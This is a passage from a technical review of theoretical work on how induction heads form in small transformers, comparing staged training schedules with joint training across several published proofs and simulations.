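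Training would also be slow. After the first layer has converged, β still has to grow to its final size at the same tiny learning rate. Ignoring constants, this second phase would last about T^(5/3) times as long as the first, or roughly 150 times at T = 20. Raising η₂ partway through would avoid this, but the training schedule would then have stages again.

Such a small ratio is sufficient for this particular argument, but it may not be necessary for joint training. The limit on β₀ allows for predicted probabilities as small as ε, although most of them are much larger in a long sequence. If a sharper proof allowed β to be of order one during stage 1, the same reasoning would give a ratio of about 1/(T² log T), or 8 × 10⁻⁴ at T = 20. Neither estimate shows whether equal rates would work.

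### What two-timescale proofs achieve

Existing theory covers two-timescale training, in which a network's layers learn at very different speeds. Most of it concerns networks with one hidden layer and no attention. In these networks, the inner weights determine features of the input, and the outer weights combine those features into the output.

The clearest example is Marion and Berthier (2023), in *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*. Their target is a piecewise constant function on the interval from 0 to 1, and each hidden neuron produces a smoothed step. The inner weight sets the step's position and the outer weight sets its height. Both layers train by gradient flow on the population loss, with the positions moving ε times as fast as the heights. (This ε is a ratio of learning rates and has nothing to do with the constant in the logarithm.)

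For fixed positions, finding the best heights is a least-squares problem with a single solution. When ε is small, the heights reach that solution almost at once and then follow it as the positions change. The proof can therefore set the heights to their best values and study only the positions. In the idealized limit of perfectly sharp steps, only the two neurons on either side of each jump move, and they move toward the jump until one reaches it. Marion and Berthier prove that for small enough ε the network recovers the target to any chosen accuracy, with high probability over the random starting positions.

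They also compared two values of ε, keeping everything else unchanged. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁵, stochastic gradient descent recovered the target almost perfectly. With ε = 1, which makes the two layers' learning rates equal, it failed because all the neurons moved and left one jump with no neuron nearby. Both runs continued until they converged, so the failure wasn't due to too little training time. This is good evidence that equal rates can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there, at least in a network with few neurons to spare.

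Their theorem gives an explicit limit on ε that shrinks at least as fast as (m + 1)^(−17/2), where m is the number of neurons. For 20 neurons, that factor alone is about 6 × 10⁻¹². The successful simulation used a far larger ratio than the limit would suggest, so the ratio of 10⁻⁷ for the attention model may also be smaller than necessary.

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, study a harder problem, in which an infinitely wide network learns an unknown function of one hidden direction in a high-dimensional input. The outer layer trains 1/ε times as fast as the inner one, so ε = 1 is plain gradient flow and ε near zero approaches layer-wise training. They prove that the network learns the function's constant part in time of order ε log(1/ε) and its linear part in time of order √ε log(1/ε). At ε = 10⁻⁴, learning the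 linear part takes about 100 times as long as learning the constant part, ignoring constant factors. This confirms part of a scenario that Berthier, Montanari and Zhou proposed without a general proof in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023).

The next part of the function, the quadratic one, was more difficult. Gerbelot and Mourrat show that the network has to keep satisfying the constraints from the constant and linear parts while it learns the quadratic one, so the earlier proposal was wrong to neglect the parts already learned. In their simulations, the simplified equations predicted that the quadratic part would start growing much too early. Their theorem covers only the start of this phase, in a simplified system. This is a little discouraging for staged proofs, because a component that has finished learning can still affect the next one, even with a wide gap between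 learning rates.

### What transfers to attention

The general strategy still works here. It is to find the best value of the fast weights for each setting of the slow ones, show that the fast weights stay near it, and study the slow weights alone. But the existing theorems don't apply, mainly because they require the output to be linear in the fast weights, which makes the loss convex in those weights. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, use the same property to eliminate the outer layer and prove convergence rates for the features.

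To imitate Algorithm 1, the first attention layer would have to learn faster than the second. But no finite scores are optimal for it, because its attention to the parent approaches one only as the parent's score lead grows without limit. Its learning speed is also proportional to β, so a large η₁ doesn't make it fast while β is tiny. This is one reason the ratio above has to be so extreme.

The opposite choice, with a fast second layer and a slow first one, is closer to the networks in these proofs and to what the reduced model seems to do at equal rates. β would then stay near its best value for the current state of copying while the first layer slowly improved. However, β sits inside a softmax, so the loss need not be convex in β either, and a proof would have to show that a suitable best value exists and stays well behaved.

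Properly separating the timescales doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves fast convergence to a new feature only from a suitable starting point, because the dynamics also have spurious local minima. In this setting, training begins with a slow phase whose length is proportional to a size parameter m, much as the 1/i factor in the attention gradient delays the learning of late rows.

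Training can also separate into fast and slow phases with a single learning rate. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes a fast phase, in which certain averages change while the covariance structure stays nearly fixed, and a phase slower by a factor of the dimension d. The reduced model has a milder separation of this kind, because the gap between its layers widens with sequence length.

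Theorists have proved convergence for a single attention layer with two groups of weights trained at once. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) trains the value and attention matrices from zero at the same learning rate, on the population loss. The proof shows by induction that symmetry keeps each matrix in a simple form throughout training, so a few changing numbers describe the whole run. The reduced model's second layer has a similar symmetry, whether or not the first layer is frozen. The first layer lacks one because each row learns its own parent at its own rate, so a joint proof would have to track all the rows at once while β changes.

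## Markov chains with several parents: three stages

When a token has several parents, a model has to learn which earlier tokens to match on and how many. Chen et al. (NeurIPS 2024) add a component that makes this choice and train it in a separate stage. They also argue that their three stages should appear even when nothing is frozen, and they trained a similar model jointly to check.

### Copying, selecting and matching

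The task is again an in-context Markov chain, but each token now depends on n earlier tokens at fixed distances, such as the previous two. The model reads L tokens from an alphabet of d symbols and predicts the next.

The first attention layer has H heads. Each head has M trainable scores, one for each distance from 1 to M, and uses the same scores at every position, regardless of the tokens' identities. Its output is a weighted average of the previous M tokens. The theorem's main case has H = M, so there is one head for each distance.

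A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then combines the heads' outputs. It has one trainable weight c_S for every set S of at most D heads. The second attention layer compares the results at position l with those at the position being predicted, and the match score is

s_l = Σ_S p_S Π_{h∈S} ⟨v_l(h), v(h)⟩, with p_S = c_S² / C_D and C_D = Σ_S c_S².

Here v_l(h) is head h's output at position l, and v(h) is its output at the position being predicted. Dividing by C_D normalises the layer, so the shares p_S add up to one. If every head copies exactly one token, the product for S is 1 when the two positions have the same tokens at every distance in S, and 0 otherwise.

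The second attention layer multiplies the scores by the matching strength a and applies softmax. With three heads and D = 2, the whole model has 17 trainable numbers: nine position scores, seven set weights and the matching strength a.

Suppose one set S* has a share of one, its heads copy correctly, and a is very large. The model then finds the earlier positions whose history on S* matches that of the current position and averages the tokens there. If no positions match, it averages all the tokens. Chen and colleagues call this a generalized induction head. With S* = {1}, it is the ordinary induction head.

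### Which set wins

While a is tiny, the set whose share grows fastest is the one with the largest modified χ² mutual information,

Ĩ(S) = E[ Σ_z μ(z)² ( Σ_e μ(e | z)² / μ(e) − 1 ) ].

The outer sum is over all combinations z of tokens at the distances in S, the inner sum is over the possible next tokens e, and the expectation is over the random transition probabilities. Ordinary χ² information has μ(z) where this formula has μ(z)². The extra factor appears because the second layer still attends almost equally to every position, so a matching history contributes in proportion to how often it occurs. If all combinations are equally likely, Ĩ(S) is the ordinary information divided by d^|S|. Adding a distance to S then increases Ĩ(S) only if it multiplies the ordinary information by more than d.

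A small example shows what this does. Let the tokens be +1 and −1, and let the next token be x with probability

½ (1 + x (b x₋₂ + c x₋₁x₋₂)),

where x₋₁ and x₋₂ are the previous two tokens. Both are parents. The number b measures the separate effect of the token two places back, and c measures the joint effect of the pair. Each sequence draws the signs of b and c at random, which doesn't change Ĩ. With M = 3 and D = 2, the values are as follows.

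| Set of distances | b = 0.2, c = 0.6 | b = 0.6, c = 0.2 | b = 0, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0.020 | **0.180** | 0 |
| {3} | 0.065 | 0.001 | **0.328** |
| {1, 2} (the parents) | **0.100** | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| {1, 3} | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.164 |
| {2, 3} | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.164 |

In the first column, the criterion picks both parents. In the second, it drops the token at distance 1, which adds too little to justify the larger set. In the third, it picks only the token at distance 3, which isn't a parent. When each token is nearly determined by the product of the previous two, the sequence almost repeats every three tokens, and the criterion favors matching on one token over matching on two because the set is smaller. In a long sequence, matching on distance 3 would predict the next token correctly 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% for matching on both parents.

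Chen and colleagues acknowledge that S* may leave out parents or include other tokens. They defend the penalty on large sets as a sensible compromise for finite sequences, in which long exact matches are rare. However, Ĩ doesn't depend on the sequence length L, so the schedule would choose the same set in a sequence of a million tokens, where every pair of parent tokens occurs many times. The penalty is partly a product of the schedule, because it comes from the tiny matching strength in the first stage.

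When all histories are equally likely, the criterion picks the exact parents in two cases. Either there is a single parent, as in the proof by Nichani and colleagues, or the designer knows n and allows only sets of size n.

### The three stages of Theorem 3.6

The theorem concerns gradient flow on the population loss. It assumes that every transition probability is at least some γ > 0, that L is large enough, and that S* beats every other set by a positive gap ΔĨ.

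Stage I trains only the set weights. The ratio between two of them changes at the rate

d/dt log(c_{S*}² / c_S²) ≈ (4a(0)/C_D) (Ĩ(S*) − Ĩ(S)),

and C_D stays constant. The ratio therefore grows exponentially, and 1 − p_{S*} shrinks exponentially. To bring it down to 1/L, the stage lasts for a time of order C_D log L / (a(0)ΔĨ).

Stage II trains the position scores. In each head in S*, the lead of the assigned distance over a rival distance grows at a rate of at least a(0)ΔĨ/2 times the attention that the rival still receives. Learning slows as the rival's attention shrinks, so the misplaced attention falls only like 1/t. Reducing it to order 1/L takes time of order L / (a(0)ΔĨ). Heads outside S* hardly matter, because the feed-forward layer no longer uses their outputs.

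Stage III trains a. At first da/dt is about Ĩ(S*)eᵃ, so growth accelerates. For large a, the theorem gives a speed of order 1/a, which would make a grow like √t, whereas its proof gives e^(−2a), which would make a grow like ½ log t. The 1/a is probably a slip, because the proof's rate fits the logarithmic growth that Chen and colleagues describe elsewhere.

The stage ends when a reaches (log L)/8, which is 0.58 for L = 100 and 1.7 for L = 1,000,000. With high probability, the final prediction differs from that of the generalized induction head by at most order L^(−1/8), so halving this bound requires a sequence 256 times as long.

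### What the heads know at the start

The theorem makes two assumptions about initialisation. The second, which also appears in the single-parent proof, is that a(0) is positive and at most of order L^(−3/2).

The first concerns the heads. Head h must start with a score for distance h that exceeds its other scores by at least

Δw = log(M − 1) − log[ (1 + ΔĨ/(14 Ĩ(S*)))^(1/(2H)) − 1 ].

The formula requires a much larger bias than the slight break in symmetry between heads that Chen and colleagues describe. The gap ΔĨ can't exceed Ĩ(S*), because the empty set has Ĩ = 0. With three heads and three distances, each head must therefore put at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned distance before training begins. In the first column of the table, the requirement is 99.6%.

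So the theorem does not show how heads divide the parents among themselves. First-layer copying is almost complete at the start, and stage II removes the last percent or so of misplaced attention. The model mainly has to learn which heads to use. A later paper, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), has a similar limitation. It proves that a first-layer head learns to divide its attention almost equally among the k previous tokens that the next token depends on, but it assumes that the layer's other head is already optimal.

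### Do separate rates produce separate stages?

One component converges exponentially, another polynomially and the last logarithmically. Because these rates differ so much, Chen and colleagues "expect that these three stages naturally arise" when all the components are trained at once.

But these rates describe how each component behaves late in its own stage, with time measured from the start of that stage. To find out which component would move first under joint training, we have to measure time for all three from the same starting point. The next table does this for the staged schedule, with a(0) = L^(−3/2) and all constants left out.

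| Stage | Behaviour near the end | Duration | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: set weights | exponential | L^(3/2) log L | 4,600 | 220,000 |
| II: heads | polynomial | L^(5/2) | 100,000 | 32,000,000 |
| III: matching strength | logarithmic | L^(1/4) | 3 | 6 |

Stage III, which has the "slow" rate, is by far the shortest. Stages I and II take so long because their speeds are proportional to a(0), which the schedule keeps near zero, while Stage III's speed has no such factor. The argument also relies on a logarithmic regime that training barely reaches in the theorem's setting. With two tokens in S*, the proof's conditions for that regime require eᵃ to be at least 65, and eᵃ reaches 65 before the stage ends only if L exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁴.

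Chen and colleagues don't work out what would happen if a could change from the beginning, so the estimate below is a rough, unproven extension of their formulas. It uses the first column of the example, with b = 0.2 and c = 0.6, and assumes that all seven sets start with equal shares and that the heads already copy correctly.

While a is small, its speed is

da/dt ≈ Σ_S p_S Ĩ(S).

The right-hand side has no factor of a. The speed is 0.038 at first and rises towards 0.10 as the correct set's share grows. The matching strength therefore reaches one after roughly 10 to 26 units of time, no matter how small a(0) was or how long the sequence is.

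The heads barely move in that time. Under the theorem's assumptions with three heads, the ratio of a head's attention on its assigned distance to its attention on a rival distance starts at 173 or more. Dividing the heads' speed by that of a suggests that this ratio rises by only about three by the time a reaches one. So the matching strength rises before stage II's work is done, which reverses the order in the theorem. The single-parent model behaves the same way when both layers are unfrozen.

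Whether a also overtakes the feed-forward layer depends on C_D. Dividing the two speeds gives

log(c_{S*}² / c_S²) ≈ 2a² (Ĩ(S*) − Ĩ(S)) / (C_D Ī),

where Ī is the average of Ĩ over the seven sets, weighted by their shares. If every set weight starts at 1, C_D is 7, and the correct set's share has grown only from 14% to about 22% when a reaches one. If every set weight starts at 0.01, C_D is 0.0007, and the correct set has about twenty times the share of its nearest rival while a is still around 0.05.

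These two models compute the same function at the start, since the normalisation cancels the overall size of the set weights, but selection comes first in one and well after matching has begun in the other. The theorem doesn't restrict C_D, so the rates alone can't determine the order of selection and matching.

The authors may still be right about the order in which the components finish. The feed-forward layer can settle quickly once a is no longer tiny, and a can keep increasing slowly long after everything else has stopped changing. As in the single-parent model, an early rise in a might also speed up copying. If the stage II formula still held at a = 1, which is doubtful, the heads would finish in time of order L rather than L^(5/2).

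A larger a can also change which set training selects. In the third column of the table, staged training selects distance 3 and cannot change that choice later, because stage III trains only a. When all the weights are trained together and a has become large, the positions that match at distance 3 already hold nearly all the attention, so raising their scores has almost no effect. Raising the scores of those that also match on both parents still improves the prediction. The gradient therefore favours {1, 2}, provided that the weight on that set hasn't decayed to almost nothing. If this reasoning is right, joint training could start with the wrong set and later switch to the parents, whereas staged training would end at a less accurate circuit.

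### The staged simulation

Chen and colleagues first tested the 17-number model with the three-stage schedule. Each sequence had L = 100 tokens from a three-symbol alphabet, with parents at −1 and −2. They drew each row of transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01 and used 9,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for validation. Each head started with a score of 3 for its own distance and 0.01 for the others, while a and all the set weights started at 0.01.

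Training used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of one, for 2,000 epochs in stage I, 50,000 in stage II and 5,000 in stage III. The share of {1, 2} became the largest within a few epochs and approached one. The first two heads then concentrated on their parents while the third stayed close to its starting point. Finally, *a* rose quickly, then slowed abruptly and kept rising slowly.

These results agree with the theorem, even though the run didn't meet its assumptions. The heads began with about 91% of their attention on the assigned distance rather than the assumed 98.9%, and a(0) was ten times L^(−3/2). This suggests that staged training works from a wider range of starting points than the proof covers. The run provides no evidence that the stages arise by themselves, because the schedule imposed their order.

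The small set weights probably also contribute to the speed of stage I. With a = 0.01 and C_D = 0.0007, the factor 4a/C_D is about 57, so at a learning rate of one, the first steps would be too large for gradient flow to describe well.

### The joint run in Appendix A

The joint experiment used the same data, with L = 100, three symbols, three heads, a window of three and D = 2. Gradient descent updated all the parameters together for 10,000 epochs, with the same loss and learning rate.

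However, the model was larger. Each first-layer head also had query, key and value matrices, which started at 0.001 times the identity. The model normalised the heads' outputs and passed them to the second attention layer alongside the feed-forward layer's output, so the second layer could match tokens without using the selector. Each head also started with a weaker bias towards its assigned distance. That distance had a score of 1 and the others had 0.01, which puts about 57% of the head's attention on the assigned distance. The other starting values appear to match those in the staged run.

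Chen and colleagues plot the loss, the share of every set, and *a* throughout training, but they show the position scores only before and after it.

| Component | Theorem, or staged run | Joint run |
|---|---|---|
| Set weights | {1, 2} leads from the start and approaches a share of one | {2, 3} leads early; {1, 2} overtakes it later and ends near 0.6, with two other sets near 0.2 |
| Heads | Heads 1 and 2 concentrate on their parents after selection is complete | Heads 1 and 2 have concentrated on their parents by the end; no curve shows when |
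| Matching strength | Starts to grow last, with an elbow | Grows with a similar elbow; the authors do not compare its timing with the change of set |

The endpoint is therefore similar but not identical. Each of the first two heads attends to its own parent, the correct set has the largest share, and *a* has grown. The query and key matrices stayed near zero and the value matrix became proportional to the identity, which supports leaving these matrices out of the simplified model. This part of the evidence is fairly good, especially because the heads started with a much weaker bias than the theorem requires.

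The incomplete selection may still matter. In the simplified model, a position gets the highest possible score only if it matches on every set with a positive share. If one of the two remaining sets includes distance 3, a very large a would make the model match on that token as well as on the parents. The effect is harder to predict in the larger model because the second layer can access the heads directly.

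In stage I of the theorem, the correct set gains on every rival from the beginning, but here a wrong set led at first. The loss fell sharply much later, when {1, 2} took over. Chen and colleagues report this and call the joint dynamics less "ideal" than the staged ones, but the appendix has too little evidence to confirm that the three stages arise in sequence. It has no curve for the heads, so we can't tell whether copying emerged before or after either of the other components.

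The data probably contributed to the false start. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 and three symbols, two draws from the same row of transition probabilities agree about 98% of the time, so the chains are almost deterministic. In a fully deterministic chain, the tokens at distances 2 and 3 determine the token at distance 1, and therefore the next token too. Adjacent pairs also have the same frequencies wherever they occur, so Ĩ({2, 3}) would exactly equal Ĩ({1, 2}). The two sets therefore probably had almost equal scores, and a small disturbance from the blurred heads or the extra matrices could have made the wrong set score higher. The later switch would also fit the argument that a larger a favours the true parents, but nobody has tested either explanation.

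The two simulations differ in architecture and head bias as well as schedule, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of freezing. Training the 17-number model jointly from the staged run's starting point would be a cleaner test, especially if repeated with several values of C_D.

Edelman and colleagues also studied joint training on a task with two parents, using in-context chains in which each token depends on the previous two. They trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer, using the Adam optimizer. The models eventually reached the Bayes-optimal solution, after long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. Their predictions resembled first the unigram strategy, then the bigram strategy and finally a trigram strategy, which uses both parents.

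If S* contains both parents, the three-stage schedule would take the model from unigrams to trigrams without a bigram phase. While a is tiny, the model's predictions stay close to unigram frequencies. During stage III, they are approximately a mixture of those frequencies and the prediction based on S*, which gets more weight as a grows. In the runs by Edelman and colleagues, matching on one parent affected the predictions before the model used both. The comparison is loose, because their transformers have no polynomial feed-forward layer.

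## Two analyses that train the second layer before the first

Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both hold the matching strength near zero while the first layer learns. Two other analyses, from 2023 and 2024, train the second layer before the first. The rough calculation for the reduced causal-structure model gave the same order when both layers train at equal rates. The order in these two analyses is therefore closer to that of ordinary training, although their models are simpler and their arguments cover only two or three gradient steps.

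### Trigger tokens

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that mixes general knowledge with information from the current sequence. Most tokens follow a global table of bigram probabilities, which is the same for every sequence and comes from pairs of characters in a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters. A few trigger tokens are exceptions. Each trigger has an output token that is chosen at random for each sequence and follows the trigger every time it appears there. If "t" is a trigger, it might always be followed by "s" in one sequence and by "m" in the next.

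A model can memorise the global table, but it has to look up a trigger's output in the sequence, which an induction head can do. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the outputs after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To see what each matrix learns, Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model. They froze the token and position embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at random values, set the query matrices to the identity, and trained only four matrices:

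- K₁, the first layer's key matrix, which decides where each position attends.
- K₂, the second layer's key matrix, which compares the current token with the stored copies.
- O₂, the second layer's output matrix, which turns the attended token into a prediction.
- W_F, a linear feed-forward layer, which can hold the global bigram table.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If two of them have length one in d dimensions, their inner product is typically about 1/√d, or 0.09 for the d = 128 of these experiments. A matrix of the form

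W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ

therefore works as a lookup table. Multiplying it by uᵢ gives roughly Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, the outputs stored for input i, plus some noise from the other entries. The frozen random matrices are useful here too, because they turn an embedding into a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the old one. A position can then hold "this token is B" and "an earlier token was A" in the same residual stream without confusing the two.

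Gradient descent builds such tables by itself. Suppose W receives an input x, and the score of answer k is the inner product of Wx with that answer's output embedding w(k). For the population cross-entropy loss, the negative gradient is

Σₖ p(k) w(k)(μₖ − μ̂ₖ)ᵀ,

where p(k) is the frequency of answer k and μₖ is the average input when k is correct. The vector μ̂ₖ is a similar average, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to k. One step therefore links each answer to whatever is more common in its inputs than the model expects, and anything equally common under all answers cancels out. This is how a matrix can pick up a useful association from an input that sums hundreds of embeddings.

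An induction head needs three such tables. K₁ links each position to the one before it, K₂ links each token to its stored copy, and O₂ links each token to its output score.

### Output matrix, second-layer keys, first-layer keys

Bietti and colleagues argue that three gradient steps can fill these tables, the first on O₂, the second on K₂ and the third on K₁. All three matrices start at zero. The derivation assumes a single trigger q and makes all the distributions uniform over N tokens. It measures the loss only at the trigger's second occurrence, at the end of a sequence of length T. It leaves out W_F because they expect W_F to learn the global table quickly, after which the remaining loss would come mainly from triggers.

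**O₂.** With untrained attention, the second layer outputs an average over the whole sequence. If the correct answer is k, token k always appears in that average because it followed the trigger the first time, while other tokens are no more common than usual. The gradient therefore teaches O₂ to map token k to output k. The model's predictions remain close to chance because the average still contains many other tokens.

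**K₂.** Once O₂ works, the second layer would lower the loss by attending more to a position that holds the answer. The gradient for K₂ therefore depends on how the first layer's output at such positions differs from its output elsewhere. The first layer hasn't learned to copy yet, so each position stores an equal average of all the tokens so far. In a sequence of eight tokens with the trigger in third and eighth place, the answer is in fourth place. The trigger makes up the following share of each stored average.

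| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 (q) | 4 (answer) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (q) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained first layer | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| First layer that copies the previous token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The answer's position contains 0.08 more of the trigger than the average position does. With a fully trained first layer, the difference would be 0.88, about ten times as large. The smaller difference is still enough to give the gradient the right direction, which links the trigger to its own stored copy. For T = 256, with the first trigger equally likely to be anywhere, the expected difference is about 0.016, roughly sixty times smaller than with perfect copying.

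Position 3 has an even larger share of the trigger, but O₂ links the token there to the wrong output, so extra attention to that position wouldn't help the prediction.

**K₁.** Once O₂ and K₂ are trained, the loss falls if the answer's position stores more of the trigger. The trigger is always one position earlier, so the gradient for K₁ links each position to the one before it.

The table gives the strength of the correct association after each step, where η is the learning rate, α is the strength stored in O₂ and α′ is the strength stored in K₂.

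| Matrix | What must already work | Strength after one step, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| O₂ | Nothing | η / (NT) |
| K₂ | O₂ | ηα / (NT²) |
| K₁, row for position t | O₂ and K₂ | ηαα′ / (T²t) |

Each gradient is proportional to the strengths already learned. If every trainable matrix in this simplified setup starts at zero, the first step of joint training can change only O₂. The second step can also change K₂, and K₁ can't change until the third. The matrices therefore begin to learn in this order even without freezing, although they could finish in a different order.

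The last row of the table also has a factor of 1/t, like the 1/i in the causal-structure model. Other things being equal, the row for position 200 initially learns twenty times more slowly than the row for position 10.

As in the causal-structure model, the second layer can learn from the weak average that an untrained first layer passes on, but the first layer gets no signal from an untrained second layer. Nichani and colleagues can train the first layer first only because they start the matching strength at a small positive value, which in effect replaces the second layer's first step.

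### How much of this is proved

Bietti and colleagues label the result informal, and several parts of the derivation are heuristic. They treat the random embeddings as orthogonal without working out how large d has to be, and they use exact averages over the data. They also change the architecture between steps. For K₂, the keys contain only the first layer's output, while the queries and values contain only the original embeddings. For K₁, the first layer attends only by position and passes on only token embeddings.

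The O₂ step also stores unwanted associations between each output and the token's blurred copy in the first layer's averages. If the first trigger is equally likely to be at any position, these are about as strong as the wanted ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that later training may remove them once attention becomes focused, but the derivation doesn't track them through that later training.

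In the K₂ step, the correct entries have a relative size of order 1/T, while the bound on the errors is of order T/N. The argument therefore guarantees a correct table only if N is much larger than T². The experiments were far from meeting this condition, with N = 65 and T² = 65,536. The bound is deliberately crude, and Bietti and colleagues say a finer calculation could reduce it considerably.

The K₁ step has the weakest justification. It uses a linear approximation of the second layer's softmax around K₂ = 0, although K₂ has just moved away from 0, and it assumes that predictions are still uniform. If K₂ has become strong, the second layer will attend to every position from the first trigger onwards, because the average at each of these positions includes the trigger, and the model will often predict the trigger itself. The gradient probably still points towards the previous position,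 but the derivation doesn't show this for a fully trained K₂.

### Runs with some matrices frozen

The experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, on batches of 512 new sequences of 256 tokens. For K₁, K₂ and O₂, Bietti and colleagues tracked a recall score, the share of inputs for which the correct output gets the largest response. For W_F, they measured how far its predictions were from the global bigram table. These measures show when each table becomes correct, even if the model's overall predictions are still poor.

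One set of runs trained the induction head alone, without W_F, on the outputs of five random triggers. Some of the matrices stayed frozen until iteration 300. Training the two key matrices while O₂ was frozen produced no learning. Training O₂ while the key matrices were frozen produced the right associations, but accuracy stayed low because attention was still nearly uniform. When the remaining matrices were unfrozen, the model learned the rest of the circuit and reached almost perfect accuracy. These results agree well with the first step of the derivation and hold with random starting weights and ordinary sampling noise.

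The evidence about the two key matrices is less direct. K₂ was easier to learn with K₁ frozen than K₁ was with K₂ frozen, and Bietti and colleagues take this to suggest that the second layer learns first. But the comparison doesn't show that K₂ finishes first when both are trained together. The researchers also found that joint training seemed to help, possibly because an improvement in one matrix strengthens the learning signal for the other. Any schedule that freezes one of them lacks this feedback.

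K₁ became correct for the first 64 positions much sooner than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the previous-token head only has to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early in the sequence. The 1/t in the gradient would have the same effect.

### Joint training on triggers and global bigrams

In another set of runs, Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together on every token. The embeddings and the other matrices stayed frozen, so this was joint training of a reduced model. The loss on ordinary tokens fell quickly as W_F approached the global bigram table. The recall score of O₂ also rose early, but this did little to improve predictions after triggers. The complete induction head took longer to form, which they attribute to the key matrices learning more slowly.

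So joint training reproduced the early part of the proposed order, in which O₂ is learned before attention works. The endpoint differed slightly from the ideal tables, because the recall score of O₂ and the match between W_F and the global table both became a little worse later in training. This probably happened because W_F also receives the induction head's output, which can affect how much weight each of the two predictions gets. A staged analysis that leaves out W_F cannot show this interaction.

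Which matrix was learned most slowly seemed to depend on the data. Training with few triggers, or only rare ones, delayed the induction head, and the recall scores suggested that O₂ was the cause, since such data contain fewer examples of outputs. Random triggers also delayed it, but in that case the key matrices appeared to be the cause, because K₂ had to store every token that might be a trigger. Bietti and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses.

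### A linear model with two states

Edelman and colleagues study in-context Markov chains, which have no global table. Their first version of the paper, from February 2024, analyses a minimal model without any softmax. When the current token is x_T, the score for token s is

f(s) = Σₜ 1[xₜ = s] Σₖ vₖ W(x_T, xₜ₋ₖ).

The vector v stands for the first layer, with vₖ as the weight on the token k places back. The matrix W stands for the second layer and compares the current token with what the first layer passes on. If v₁ = 1 is the only nonzero entry of v and W is the identity, the model counts which tokens have followed x_T so far, which is the bigram strategy. If only v₀ is nonzero and all the entries of W are equal, the model counts all tokens, which is the unigram strategy.

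The analysis covers chains with two states, which repeat with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both drawn uniformly between zero and one. Every entry of W and v starts at the same constant c, so the first layer passes on an unweighted sum of everything so far. The loss is a margin loss, which applies a penalty whenever the correct token's score doesn't exceed the others by a set margin. The margin is so large that the loss is effectively linear during the two steps.

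At T = 100, the leading terms of the gradient give these changes after one step at learning rate η.

| Weight | Change, in units of cη |
|---|---|
| Diagonal entries of W | 78 |
| Off-diagonal entries of W | 20 |
| v₀ (the current position) | 5.7 |
| v₁ (one place back) | 5.6 |

The second layer already favours matching tokens by a factor of about four. The first layer has changed much less, and in no useful direction. Its weights decline smoothly with distance, and the largest is v₀, so they do not yet single out the previous token.

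### Why W aligns before there is anything to match

The diagonal of W can arise because token frequencies differ between sequences, even when the tokens within each sequence are independent and there is no parent to copy. Suppose A has probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the others. The gradient for W(A, A) is then proportional to (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the gradient for W(A, B) to 0.09. The matching entry grows more than four times as fast, although an induction head would be useless on these sequences.

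It grows because token frequencies vary between sequences. If the current token is A, the sequence probably contains many As, so the next token is probably also A. Linking A with earlier As therefore improves the prediction. The leading term in the two-state gradient works the same way, so the second layer's alignment at first reflects token counts more than transitions.

If q₁ = q₂, both states are equally common in the long run and this source disappears. The gradient for W is then smaller by a factor of about T, but its leading term is entirely diagonal. Edelman and colleagues get an infinite coefficient for that term, but the true gradient is finite. Their expansion for long sequences fails for chains that almost never change state.

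### The second step and its curriculum

Once W has a stronger diagonal, v gets a useful gradient. The current token now responds more to copies of itself, so it matters which earlier token each position passes on. When q₁ = q₂ = q, the extra gradient for vₖ is proportional to the average of (2q − 1)^(k+1), the quantity in the earlier two-symbol table for the causal-structure proof. Positive and negative values cancel when k is even, so only odd distances get the extra gradient.

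| Places back | Gradient relative to v₁, q uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient relative to v₁, q within 0.1 of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.0007 |

If q were spread over the whole range, the first layer would learn to attend not only one place back but also three and five places back, and those extra places don't help the finished circuit. Edelman and colleagues avoid this with a curriculum, a planned change of training data. The first step uses all two-state chains, and the second uses only chains with q₁ = q₂ = q, where q is within a small distance δ of one half. In these hard examples, each token is almost random. They nearly eliminate the gradient for three or more places back, because that gradient depends on higher powers of a small number.

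The second step also uses weight decay with a coefficient of one, which erases the old weights and leaves only the new update. The informal statement mentions decay only for the second layer, but the proof applies it to both layers. The matrix W from the first step therefore only gives v the right gradient, and a new, purely diagonal W replaces it. As T grows, the model's scores approach the bigram counts times a factor of order δ⁴, with an error of order δ⁶.

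Both layers update at each step in this theorem, so in that respect it is closer to joint training than the staged proofs are. But changing the data, learning rate and weight decay after a single step is at least as artificial as freezing a layer.

### Which learning rate is larger

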